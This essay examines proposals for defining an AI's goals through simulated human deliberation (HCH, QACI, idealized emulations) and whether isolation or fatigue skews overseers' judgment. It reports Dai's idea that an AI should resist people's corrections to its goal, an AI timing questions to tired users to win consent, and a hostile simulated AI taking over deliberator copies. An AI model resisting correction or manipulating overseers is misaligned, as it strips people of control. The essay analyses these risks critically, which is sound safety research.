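Suppose three workers in turn use a box of letters to find out why a woman cut her brother out of her will. The first sorts the letters and notes that the tone changed in 1983. The second reads the letters from that year and finds a quarrel about a boat. The third checks whether the siblings made up, then writes the answer. Nobody remembers anything from an earlier session, so if the first worker misread a date and didn't mention that the handwriting was bad, the others have no reason to recheck it.

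Workers can also divide a task instead of passing it along. Ought's example is 351 × 5,019. The worker at the top could ask three others for 300 × 5,019, 50 × 5,019 and 1 × 5,019, then add 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019 to get 1,761,669. Each of the others may ask further questions. If there are six levels and everyone above the bottom level asks three questions, 364 workers spend fifteen minutes each on the task, for a total of 91 hours.

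When there is no limit on the number of questions, the result is HCH (short for "humans consulting HCH"), an imagined person who can consult copies of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on forever. Each copy is like a manager who can delegate anything but has to explain it in writing to someone with no background on the task.

With real people, even the nested version soon no longer has a single deliberator. The worker at the top can't wait for hours of other people's work and still finish in fifteen minutes. Ought prefers to stop the clock while she waits and then give the next step to someone else. That person has only her notes to continue from, so anything she didn't write down is lost.

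Short sessions allow some protection that a long stay in a box doesn't. A worker can pass on a document without reading it. Ought suggests that if a piece of information would make a worker malfunction, the group might handle it in small parts so that nobody has to see the whole. That could help with a manipulative or very upsetting text. But Ought does not specify the workers' surroundings, or whether they have slept. If *H* is one simulated person who always starts in the same state, and that state includes a headache, every session will start with the headache.

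### The same day again

The AI safety researcher Tamsin Leake proposes a scheme called question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), which uses day-long sessions. In Leake's illustration, a woman called Cindy sits at a computer, and the AI's program sends her a gigabyte of random data. She thinks about it for a day and sends a reply, and the rest of the program starts only after that.

The random data contains no information about Cindy or her values. Like a very long postcode, it identifies exactly which part of the world's history the AI should reason about, the day between that file and that reply. The AI's goal depends on what Cindy would have replied if the file had instead asked her what that goal should be.

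Cindy would probably need more than a day for that, so she can reply with her notes and ask for the day to be run again with those notes in the file. The next Cindy wakes up on the same morning, opens the file and carries on. The chain ends when one of them replies with an agreed phrase followed by a goal written as mathematics.

A thousand repetitions would give about 2.7 years of thought, but Cindy would never be more than a day older. She would not have time to miss her friends, fall out with a colleague or sleep on a decision.

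Cindy's reading time limits her more than the gigabyte does. A gigabyte holds about a billion letters, and at 250 words a minute she could read roughly 720,000 letters in eight hours, so a full file would take her nearly 1,400 working days. Leake suggests that the file could include software that successive Cindys improve and use to pass on what they know, but each new Cindy would have to trust most of it unchecked.

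One advantage of QACI over relying on a living adviser is that the AI cannot flatter or frighten Cindy into a convenient reply, because her day is over before the AI starts. Leake also expects the AI to have no reason to distort its predictions of her, because its goal depends on what she would actually have said.

The scheme does not avoid the hypothetical problem, though. Leake requires Cindy to understand the plan beforehand, and she knows the real file is random, so a Cindy who opens the file and finds a sensible question can work out that she isn't the real one. She may start to wonder what happens to her in the evening. A critic who raised this question suggested saving the copies so they could live on later. Leake agreed, and added that the AI could also recompute them. Leake would accept a day's existence to improve the chances of saving the world, but another user might spend that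 day differently if she expected it to be her last.

### Familiar surroundings

Dai's proposal gives its imagined people the closest thing to an ordinary good life. He imagines whole-brain emulations, which are detailed simulations of particular people's brains, living together in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual world. The AI's ultimate goal would refer to the views this group would hold once further reflection no longer changed them.

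Working out the imagined group's views would take far more computing power than an early AI would have. Dai therefore suggests giving the AI a hint that it can serve the group for now by learning from living people. If those people's values later became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out the group's views directly.

Dai says the AI should resist, from the start, living people's attempts to change its ultimate goal, since it might not be able to tell when they had become corrupted. If the designer describes the imagined group incorrectly, the people who notice will be unable to correct the mistake, and the AI will treat their protests as a sign of corruption.

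Dai thinks the risk is worth considering because of how machine-learning systems fail. An image classifier can work well on pictures like those it learned from and make absurd mistakes on others, especially pictures designed to fool it. Human values also developed in a limited range of situations. Dai suspects they make sense only within a small region of possible situations and become more or less random outside it.

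Dai had counted moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. One critic thought that reflection is the danger and gut feelings are the safety check. On this view, someone whose grand theory requires killing a class of people, but who feels that killing so many is wrong, should trust the feeling.

Dai replied that gut feelings are unreliable outside the situations that shaped them. He gave the example of a computer game that accidentally evolves a species of apparently sentient creatures. Most people have no reliable gut feeling about whether the player should feel free to turn the game off, and always leaving it on isn't safe either, because it may waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

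Dai came to think that gut feelings and reflection should check each other. But he warned that both can be wrong in the same direction, and that one can overrule the other. He mentioned Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible cases in which people exploited these weaknesses in others.

The comparison with image classifiers may make people look more fragile than they are. As another critic pointed out, classifiers fail on pictures that are almost identical to ones they handle well, whereas human reasoning has coped with cities, contracts and nuclear power. But Dai's conclusion doesn't require people to be as fragile as classifiers. An AI could change the world faster than people have ever had to adapt, and could argue more persuasively than any cult leader.

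Familiar surroundings also influence judgment. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suggests that people's moral views depend heavily on their environment, particularly on the competition for status around them. Emulated people who live with friends and colleagues would still compete for status, and a group could settle on a view because nobody wanted to be the first to doubt it.

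The four designs give the deliberator very different lives:

| Design | Time | Memory | Company | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's 2012 definition | Unlimited | Continuous | Nobody at first, then whoever the person creates | Whatever the person builds |
| Short tasks and HCH | 15 minutes per session | Only what others write down | Other workers or copies, through messages | Not specified |
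| QACI | One day, repeated | Starts again each morning, apart from the file | Whoever is around on the real day | The user's own, on that day |
| Idealized people | Until their views settle | Presumably continuous | Other emulated people | Familiar, safe and supportive |

### How small failures add up

A scheme that uses many sessions has many chances to go wrong. One critic of QACI imagined that, after millions of repetitions, a truck hits Cindy on a walk and no reply arrives, or she drops a coffee cup on the keyboard and the AI interprets the resulting gibberish as mathematics and pursues it as a goal.

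If each session has a chance *p* of going wrong, and the failures are independent, the chance that *n* sessions all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 0.1 per cent per session, the chance that all go well is about 90 per cent for 100 sessions, about 37 per cent for 1,000, and less than one in 20,000 for 10,000. To have a 99 per cent chance that 1,000 sessions all go well, the designer would need to reduce the failure rate to about one in 100,000.

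Nested tasks have the same problem. Ought notes that the chance of at least one failure rises with the number of calls to a worker. In the tree of 364 workers, if each has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, there is a 69 per cent chance that nobody fails. A mistake at the bottom may not matter much if the worker above notices it, but a mistake at the top spoils the whole answer.

These figures assume that nobody corrects a failure. If the next person caught nine out of ten failures, only 0.01 per cent of sessions would do lasting damage, and a chain of 1,000 would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. Ought suggests letting workers go back and improve earlier answers, and letting them inspect the whole tree of questions. Inspecting the tree is meant to address a harder kind of failure, in which each step looks right to the person doing it but the overall result is still bad. Ought concedes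 that this may be circular. To find such failures, a group of people who each see only a small part would have to understand a huge piece of reasoning, and the group may not yet be able to do that.

To guard against the truck and the coffee, Leake proposes that each step put 1,000 slightly different versions of the question to 1,000 copies of Cindy. A program would discard missing or garbled replies and pass the rest to the next step. Except at the very beginning, the chain would never depend on just a few copies.

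This works very well against accidents. If each copy has a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident, a step loses one copy on average. The chance that a step loses more than ten is about one in 100 million, and the chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 steps is about one in 100,000. The remaining 990 or more replies should be enough.

The repair does much less against a change that all the copies share. Suppose Cindy woke up on the real day slightly anxious about money, and her plan includes a reserve for emergencies. Each Cindy looks at the figure in the notes and raises it by 0.1 per cent. After 1,000 days the reserve is 2.7 times its original size. Having 1,000 copies at each step makes no difference, because they all wake up with the same anxiety and all raise the figure, so the program finds no odd reply to discard. Correlated error is also why extra labels from tired raters are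 so unhelpful.

Varying the question would help if the anxiety affected only some versions of it. Two of Leake's other suggestions seem more promising. One is to record many different days and choose among them at random, so that a bad night would affect only the copies from the next day. The other is to include many different people. Neither would remove a bias that everyone shares, and more people would also bring more arguments and alliances.

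Leake admits having no solution for one shared failure, in which a strange idea spreads from copy to copy until it dominates the group, but considers it unlikely enough to go on with the plan. The same critic also imagined that someone else in a simulated world builds a hostile AI, which realises it is in a simulation and sends back its own goal as Cindy's reply. Leake first hoped that 1,000 copies checking one another might catch this, then conceded that such an AI could probably take over all of them.

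### Can deliberators correct their own conditions?

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong doubts that any procedure of this kind can define what people value. We can learn about someone's values by watching her choices, asking her, noticing what she regrets, or working out what she would conclude after long reflection. In everyday life these methods mostly give the same answer. Armstrong compares them to a thermometer and a barometer in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms, where both always indicate the same weather. In more varied weather, their readings would conflict. An AI could create conditions so unusual that the methods for learning someone's values also give conflicting answers, and Armstrong thinks we need a theory of what values are before we can say which method to trust.

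Dai asked why a group of people in an ideal setting, trying their best to work out what humans value, wouldn't come close to the truth, and how we could if they couldn't. Armstrong answered that social pressure could lead the group astray, or that its members might become "very twisted" in ways nobody can yet predict. They might also fall for what he calls a siren world, one optimised to look attractive that may actually be terrible. Since we can describe these outcomes in advance and recognise them as failures, we must already mean something by "human values" other than whatever the group would say.

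That argument shows that an answer isn't right just because the group gave it. The answer may still be right, and there may be no better way to find out. Similarly, a court may have good reason to rely on a jury's verdict, even though the verdict doesn't make a man guilty.

A second commenter argued that the deliberators could deal with the failures Armstrong described themselves. If we can foresee that people in such a setting may become twisted, they can too. They could develop a theory of how it happens, quarantine part of the process, and watch that part from outside. They would then fix any fault that only needs to be noticed as soon as they thought of it.

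Armstrong called this an almost fully general counterargument, because one can answer any objection by leaving it to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of these problems himself, and he didn't trust other people to think of them just because they were in an ideal setting. They might also notice the problems too late, after they had altered themselves. Including many different people would make it more likely that someone notices, but it would also increase the risk from social pressure.

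The commenter then asked why we should be in a better position than the deliberators. Armstrong answered that we understand the pressures on us now much better than those on simulated people in the future, and that we agree more with our present values than with whatever theirs might become. He would therefore settle questions about values early and leave technical questions to the deliberators.

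A third participant suggested that we may not need a complete theory first. It might be enough to make sure the deliberators start with the most important considerations and can work out the rest. Armstrong agreed, though he still saw a theory of human values as a direct way to supply some of those considerations.

This compromise deals well with faults that people overlook because nobody has told them, since designers could give the deliberators a list of every fault Armstrong and others have thought of. It helps less with faults that change how the deliberators judge the list. A man who moves to a remote island may promise himself that he will phone his sister if he ever starts drinking before noon. The promise works as long as he still thinks drinking before noon is a problem. If his standards slip along with his habits, he may remember the promise but see no reason to keep it.

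Unlike the man on the island, a simulated deliberator could save a copy of herself on the first day and ask it to review her conclusions every year. The copy's standards would not have slipped, but it would not have learned anything either, so it might reject an insight that took her years to reach. Deciding which of them is right raises the same difficulty as deciding whether someone endorses a change in her values.

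QACI builds in such a review, because every Cindy starts fresh from the first morning. A recommendation in the notes that would have shocked her the day before will still shock her. A chain of short sessions may therefore protect against a slow change in the person better than centuries of continuous thought. But the notes can still change. Each Cindy has only a day to judge them, and their writer knows exactly which arguments convince her. After 1,000 rounds, the remaining ideas will be the ones that persuaded Cindy every time, and they may not be true.

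### What sheltered people may not know

Keeping deliberators safe and comfortable could make them worse at judging lives that lack safety and comfort. According to an account from a discussion of Dai's proposal, the journalist Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate people until he underwent it himself, and then quickly changed his mind. He must already have known that it was very unpleasant, since that is why anyone would think it useful for interrogation, but the experience evidently taught him something that descriptions had not.

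The critic who raised this concluded that he would often trust real people in difficult circumstances more than idealized people who consider those circumstances from afar. He also mentioned the familiar worry about paternalism in charities, where comfortable donors decide what poor people need. Hardship is also an unfamiliar situation for sheltered deliberators, so Dai's own argument is a reason to distrust their judgment of it.

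Dai replied that the deliberators could have such experiences, including waterboarding, once they had worked out how to do so safely. Unlike real people, they would not have to face strange new situations before they were ready. Another defender of the approach similarly argued that if someone thinks a certain experience would improve her views, her idealized version can choose to have it. The critic accepted this and withdrew his claim about trusting real people more.

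He may have given up too easily. In the same discussion he noted that an idealized person would probably choose not to be waterboarded, even if the experience mattered for deciding what should happen to others. Hitchens did volunteer for it, but a deliberator who wanted to judge every kind of life from experience would also have to volunteer for famine, bereavement and life in prison, and would suffer for centuries.

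She would also have to decide which experiences improve judgment before having them. Most people would agree that being waterboarded taught Hitchens something about waterboarding. They might be less sure that a deliberator had learned something if she took a drug that makes everything seem profound and then reported that everyone should take it. Her later approval wouldn't settle the matter, because the drug may have caused that too. It would be safer for some deliberators to have the experience and for others who haven't had it to question them afterwards. The questioners would still need some way to tell insights from effects of the drug.

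Christiano later proposed a version that avoids much of the seclusion. The 2012 definition relied on people who were very unlike those in the real world and might therefore reach bad conclusions, which he had come to see as a minor drawback. In the new version, a person hands the decision to a possible future self, who can hand it on again. These future selves would live in the real world, with an AI to protect them. Ideally, nobody would ever conclude from her surroundings that she was one of the imagined people responsible for the AI's goal.

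They would have jobs, neighbours and bad winters, so they would know far more about ordinary hardship than someone in a perfect study. But Christiano sees a problem with asking them how well things have gone. The AI compares many possible futures and brings about one that the people in it approve of. Suppose a woman in one of these futures realises that her society went wrong fifty years ago. If she says so, the AI should choose a different future, in which she and her children may never exist, so she has a strong reason to say that things turned out fine.

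## Does the evidence carry over to oversight? The argument premise by premise

The worry about a tired rater and the worry about someone who thinks alone for centuries depend on the same argument. It has four premises:

1. Isolation, confinement, monotony or time pressure shifts people's judgment or the values they state.
2. The settings in which people oversee AI share the conditions that cause the shift.
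3. The shift changes the answers that the oversight scheme uses.
4. Pooling many answers, or asking again, does not remove the change.

If all four are true, the AI will learn from views that people would not hold in ordinary life.

Some schemes are at risk even if pooling works, because they rely on one person's judgment. A company that trains a reward model on thousands of labels can hope that errors average out. But when someone approves an AI agent's actions on her own, her answers aren't pooled with other people's, and one careless approval may be enough to delete a customer database. A scheme that follows a single secluded deliberator has the same weakness, even if it uses many copies of that person, as QACI does, because the copies all start in the same mood.

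The premise about shared conditions matters only when the evidence comes from a different setting. Researchers can observe raters directly, and if they find raters drifting at work, they don't need to show that the work resembles a polar station. Polar and chamber studies are therefore most necessary for imagined deliberators, whom nobody can observe, and least for raters.

### Do people change?

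The evidence for the first premise is strongest on attention. People who watch for rare events miss more of them as time passes, and crews who slept five hours a night reacted more slowly as the weeks went by. The evidence on values is weaker. Benevolence fell among the astronauts and in both Moscow crews but rose in the Chinese crew, and none of these studies had a control group.

A sceptic can also point out that most people in isolation are fine. *Increasing fidelity in lunar and martian analogs for behavioral health and performance* (2025), a review by researchers at NASA and the contractor KBR, reports that most people who winter in Antarctica show no clinically significant changes. But clinical significance is too high a threshold for oversight, because a rater doesn't have to be ill to pick a different reply.

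### Are the conditions the same?

The settings differ in almost everything that could plausibly affect a person.

| | Winter-over | Chamber study | Rater's shift | Imagined deliberator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | About a year | One week to 17 months | Minutes to a working day, often repeated for months | 15 minutes to centuries |
| Danger | Extreme cold, no rescue in winter | Low, with help nearby | None physically, but some material is distressing | Whatever the designer allows, usually none |
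| Company | The same small crew | The same 4 to 6 people | Often nobody at work, friends and family afterwards | Nobody, copies of oneself, or a simulated community |
| Freedom to leave | None in winter | At any time, at the mission's expense | At any time, at the cost of pay | Often only by giving an answer |
| Selection | Usually strict, but not everywhere | Strict | For skills more than stability | Up to the designer |
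| Workload | A full-time job at the station | Scheduled tasks and staged emergencies, sometimes short nights | Many similar judgments, often in a hurry | One enormous question |

*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* mentions a suggestion to run simulated thinkers until they agree about the nature of consciousness, and the timescale of centuries comes from there. No crew has done anything like this.

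Whether a finding carries over to oversight depends more on its cause than on how closely the settings resemble each other overall. The Concordia crew's growing suspicion may have come from living too close to the same people for too long. A rater who works at home and meets her sister for dinner has no such reason for suspicion, but a small community of simulated people might become suspicious after living together for centuries. Benevolence may have fallen because crews could do so little for anyone outside, which would apply to a secluded deliberator but hardly to the rater. The effects of short sleep are more likely to carry over to raters than to simulated people, because a rater with two jobs may often sleep too little, while a designer can start a simulated person well rested.

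Researchers seldom know which condition caused an effect, because the conditions occur together. This is a problem even for space researchers, who only want to know whether a finding from one isolated setting will hold in another. They call an analog's resemblance to a real mission its fidelity, which covers the surroundings, the work and the crew. The 2025 review describes a trade-off between realism and control. Polar stations offer real danger and isolation, but the crew has other work to do, its size can change during the stay, and scientists can rarely assign anyone to a controlled condition. Chambers allow control, but the people inside may never feel separated from Earth.

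The review cites preliminary evidence that only one of four campaigns at HERA, NASA's chamber in Houston, produced ratings of stress and workload similar to those on the International Space Station. It was the campaign in which crews had five hours in bed on weeknights.

The reviewers conclude that chambers need to become more like spaceflight. The result also raises a doubt about the campaign that did match, because matching scores are weak evidence that the causes match. An astronaut may feel stressed about an upcoming spacewalk, while a volunteer in Houston may feel stressed because she has been sleeping badly. They could give identical ratings, but more sleep would help only the volunteer.

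Even simulations built to imitate a setting usually fail to match how strongly crews react in it, so figures from a polar station shouldn't be expected to fit a rater working at home. Because that comparison was about the strength of reactions, a milder setting might still show the right direction of an effect. But it would be a mistake to carry over the size of an effect, such as the fall in the astronauts' benevolence.

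The difficulty is not new. Davies's *Human and Experimental Factors in Protracted Isolation Studies* describes naval volunteers who lived in a sealed chamber for up to 81 days. Planning the studies raised questions that neither experience nor logic could answer. AI companies at least have an advantage over space agencies, which cannot yet study a crew on Mars, because they can already study their raters at work.

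Bed-rest studies come closest to the case of a deliberator who is entirely alone. Volunteers lie with their heads tilted slightly down for 60 days or more, usually alone, to imitate the effects of weightlessness. According to the same review, their mood worsened over time, they reported more mental fatigue and stress, and these ratings worsened further during recovery. The reviewers suggest that isolation may be partly responsible, but lying head down for two months is probably stressful in itself.

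### Which way selection cuts

Agencies usually screen crews for stability, and companies don't screen most raters this way. Severe reactions would therefore probably be more common among raters than among crews in the same conditions, since screening is meant to exclude the people most likely to break down.

For milder effects, the direction is less clear. If raters who find the work unbearable quit after a week, those who remain are also a selected group, though not selected for good judgment. Stability may also be the wrong trait to screen for, since a woman who has crossed Greenland on skis might suffer more from 200 similar chatbot replies than a retired postal clerk who likes a quiet routine.

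Researchers could study this in Antarctica. Crews at stations such as McMurdo no longer undergo psychological screening, according to the 2025 review, so researchers could compare their results with those of crews who take the same tests at a station that still screens. The comparison would have to allow for differences in crew size.

Requiring seclusion also affects who can take part. Some courts sequester juries, keeping jurors together overnight, away from their families and the news. A 1995 New York law let judges in many criminal trials send deliberating jurors home instead. Lippman, in *Separation and Sequestration of Deliberating Juries in Criminal Trials*, reports that this made juries more representative, because people who could not stay away from home for family or religious reasons were now able to serve. An oversight scheme that required a month in seclusion would exclude many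 of the same people, and perhaps leave some of their values unrepresented.

### When a shift changes the answer

Many questions have answers so clear that a moderate shift in mood or attention wouldn't change people's judgments. For example, a lonely rater can still see that a computer program doesn't run. In the ibuprofen example, rested raters favoured the careful reply by 0.2 points, and tiredness shifted the difference by 0.6, enough to reverse the preference. If rested raters had favoured the careful reply by 3 points, the same shift would have reduced its share of the votes only from 95 to 92 per cent. The third premise is therefore most plausible for close questions, including many that require people to weigh one value against another.

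It becomes much more plausible if the AI can choose when to ask. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) considers an advanced AI that learns its values by asking people questions and would prefer some answers to others. It could choose whom to ask, use leading questions, or wait until people were particularly tired or alert. Suppose 60 per cent of users would refuse to let an AI read their emails when they are alert, but only 45 per cent when they are tired. If half of the questions arrive at each time, 52.5 per cent of users refuse. If the AI asks only when users are tired, 55 per cent agree and it gets permission. Even a small average effect of tiredness can therefore change the outcome when the AI chooses the timing.

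A better objection is that deliberators with centuries to think have time to recover and reconsider, so a bad mood in year 3 may not matter if they give their answer in year 300. That depends on whether they can still recognise what went wrong, which Armstrong and his critics disagree about.

### Do the changes cancel out?

The six men in Mars-500 reacted very differently to confinement. If that is typical, pooling people's answers should remove much of the effect.

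The isolation studies give fairly good evidence that some people change, but the fourth premise requires many people to change in the same direction. Effects that most people share are the best candidates for meeting that requirement. Nearly anyone attends less well after a night without sleep, and panels who saw an AI's answer tended to repeat its mistakes. Pooling people's judgments won't help much with shared errors like these, though asking someone again may help if they have slept in the meantime.

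This variety is a problem for a scheme with a single deliberator, because its designer can't know in advance which of the six men the deliberator will resemble.

### Could seclusion improve judgment?

Even if people answer differently in seclusion, their new answers may be better. Monks and novelists seek seclusion to escape interruptions and the people whose approval they care about.

In *Balance between solitude and socializing*, Weinstein, Vuorre and colleagues (2023) had 178 British and American adults reconstruct how they spent each day for three weeks. Time counted as solitude only if a person wasn't talking to or messaging anyone. On days with more solitude, people felt lonelier and less satisfied, but also less stressed and freer from pressure. The harm shrank or disappeared when they had chosen to be alone, and those who generally spent more time alone were not lonelier overall.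 This fits the idea that solitude relieves social pressure, but feeling freer doesn't mean that people think better. The participants were also alone for hours rather than months.

*Are you alone?* describes some laboratory experiments in which choice made no significant difference, perhaps because everyone knew the session would soon be over. Strong feelings, both pleasant and unpleasant, subsided when young adults spent time alone. But when they could choose, they were much more likely to sort pencils than to sit with their thoughts. *The Many Ways of Experiencing Solitude* reports that young adults who spent their solitude thinking tended to be lonelier, while spending it on an activity was not linked to loneliness. A life designed for deliberation should therefore probably include other activities, such as gardening.

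The best evidence that people can function better in seclusion comes from the Shamatha Project, a study of three-month meditation retreats in Colorado in 2007. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* reports that the project followed 60 experienced meditators and found improvements in sustained attention and in managing emotions. In one test, described in *The Influence of Buddhist Meditation Traditions on the Autonomic System and Attention*, 29 of them watched lines appear on a screen and pressed a button for the short ones, which made up a tenth of the total. People normally get worse at this as the test goes on. The meditators' decline was smaller halfway through the retreat and after it than before it, although three months of monotony might have been expected to make it larger.

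However, they also trained for five hours a day, mostly in paying attention. According to *Shifting Baselines*, the comparison group carried on with daily life, flew in about three days before each test to get used to the altitude, and had its own retreat later. The improvement may therefore come from the training, the seclusion or both. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a group that did the same training at home.

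Better attention also doesn't guarantee sensible conclusions. *I was trying to save the world* (Solomonova, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews with 68 meditators whose difficulties had mostly begun during retreats. Thirty-three described delusion-like ideas. One believed that a teacher's remark about a tree was a personal message. Another worked out exactly what to do about a job and believed the plan was a wonderful insight, but thought "What was I thinking?" as soon as the retreat ended.

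The researchers had looked for people with difficulties, so these figures don't show how common such ideas are. *The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation* gives estimates that 31 to 58 per cent of meditators in general have intense and unpleasant experiences and about 9 per cent have trouble functioning. Most of those experiences need not involve false beliefs.

For oversight, the content of the delusion-like ideas is more worrying than their number. The most common was a sense of special knowledge, which 13 of the 33 reported, and people were particularly inclined to keep treating it as genuine. Long practice did not seem to protect people. Those with delusion-like ideas had meditated regularly for an average of 8.2 years before their difficulties began, compared with 5.3 years for the others. A secluded deliberator's feeling that she has finally understood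 something is therefore poor evidence that she has.

There is little evidence on how seclusion affects juries' decisions. Lippman reports that when New York let more jurors go home, the predicted rise in mistrials did not occur. Sequestration may have added little protection in those trials. But the law excluded the most serious violent crimes, where outside pressure may be strongest, and news coverage might lead a jury to reach its verdict sooner rather than cause a mistrial. The Jury Expert lists long trials and boredom among the sources of stress for jurors, but notes that there is little research on how stressed jurors decide.

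Critics of sequestration also suspect that some jurors give in to the majority because they want to go home. Sequestering a group removes pressure from outsiders but may increase the pressure its members put on each other.

### Safeguards

Several precautions would make sense even if only some of the premises are true. The easiest to copy is to ask the same questions before, during and after. NASA already does this with a standard set of tests for astronauts, so the method works for detecting change. An oversight scheme should include more than one round of questions afterwards, because the bed-rest volunteers got worse after they were up again. Repeating the questions doesn't show which answer to use when they differ, though, and people may remember what they said last time.

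Varying the settings in which raters work would help locate the cause of their choices. If raters at home, in an office and on different shifts all choose the same reply, no single one of those settings can explain the choice. The 2025 review recommends standard measures for a similar reason, so that researchers can compare stations and chambers. Varying raters' settings is still only a proposal.

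Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who supervise AI agents, but this is also untested. It could do harm if it changes who people work with as well as what they do. The astronauts' benevolence was lowest around the time half of the crew changed, so it may be wiser to rotate tasks and keep friendly colleagues together.

Outside contact has slightly better support. Some of the meditators changed their minds about their ideas after talking to teachers, psychiatrists or others, and New York's jurors went home at night without the trouble some people had predicted. Neither case is a proper test, and contact makes manipulation possible again. Deliberators might be allowed to call family, but not anyone who would profit from their answer.

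A right to stop does little good if using it has serious consequences. All six Mars-500 men could have left, and none did. A rater who forfeits her pay by stopping, or a deliberator whose silence leaves an AI without a goal, is hardly free to stop either. Companies could pay for interrupted sessions, and designers could specify something safe for the AI to do if no answer comes, just as courts can declare a mistrial when a jury reaches no verdict. Finally, someone other than the AI should decide when people receive its questions, to prevent the trick that Armstrong describes.

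### A direct test

Researchers could test the second and third premises on working raters. For a month, 120 raters would take a three-minute reaction test and rate their mood at random moments, both during their usual work and on days off. If their scores at the end of a shift matched those at the same hour on a day off, the shift would not be causing the slower reactions and low mood seen in some crews, and the case for shared conditions would be much weaker for these raters.

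The raters would then judge two equivalent sets of 50 pairs of replies, one after a long, repetitive shift with a tight quota and the other at the same hour after short, varied work with no quota. A coin toss would decide which day came first and which set was used on each. Some pairs would have a known right answer, and others would set honesty against kindness or caution against convenience. Further sessions could change the quota and the variety separately, to distinguish the effects of hurry from those of monotony.

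Suppose the careful reply gets 55 per cent of the votes on easy days and 50 per cent on hard ones. If the labels were independent, researchers would need about 1,560 per condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. But labels from the same person tend to be alike. If each rater gave 50 labels with a correlation of 0.05, the number needed would rise by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, to about 5,400 labels per condition, which would take 108 raters. Testing each rater on both easy and hard days should reduce the number needed, unless raters differ greatly in how they react to a hard day.

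To test whether the shift reaches the AI, the researchers would train one reward model on hard-day labels and another on easy-day labels, then use each to train a copy of the same small language model. Two models always differ a little by chance, so they should also train pairs of models on random halves of the easy-day labels, using the same number of labels for every model. If the hard-day and easy-day models differ no more than those pairs do, the third premise fails for this kind of training, at least at this scale. A month later, the raters could look at their own conflicting choices, without the dates, and say which ones they stand by.

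Studying deliberators requires a different experiment. Volunteers could spend 30 days on a difficult moral question, with the same reading and the same amount of thinking time. Researchers would randomly assign them to stay alone in a comfortable cottage, share a cottage with three others, or remain at home. The volunteers would give their answers and reasons before the month, weekly during it, and one and six months afterward. Assessors who did not know where each volunteer had stayed would evaluate the reasons.

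If the cottage groups changed their minds in seclusion and changed them back at home, designers should be wary of using answers given on the last day of seclusion. If the new answers lasted, and the reasons for them also persuaded people who had stayed at home, seclusion may have helped. A month of seclusion can't show the effects of a century of it, and the volunteers would also know that they were real and that somebody was expecting them back.
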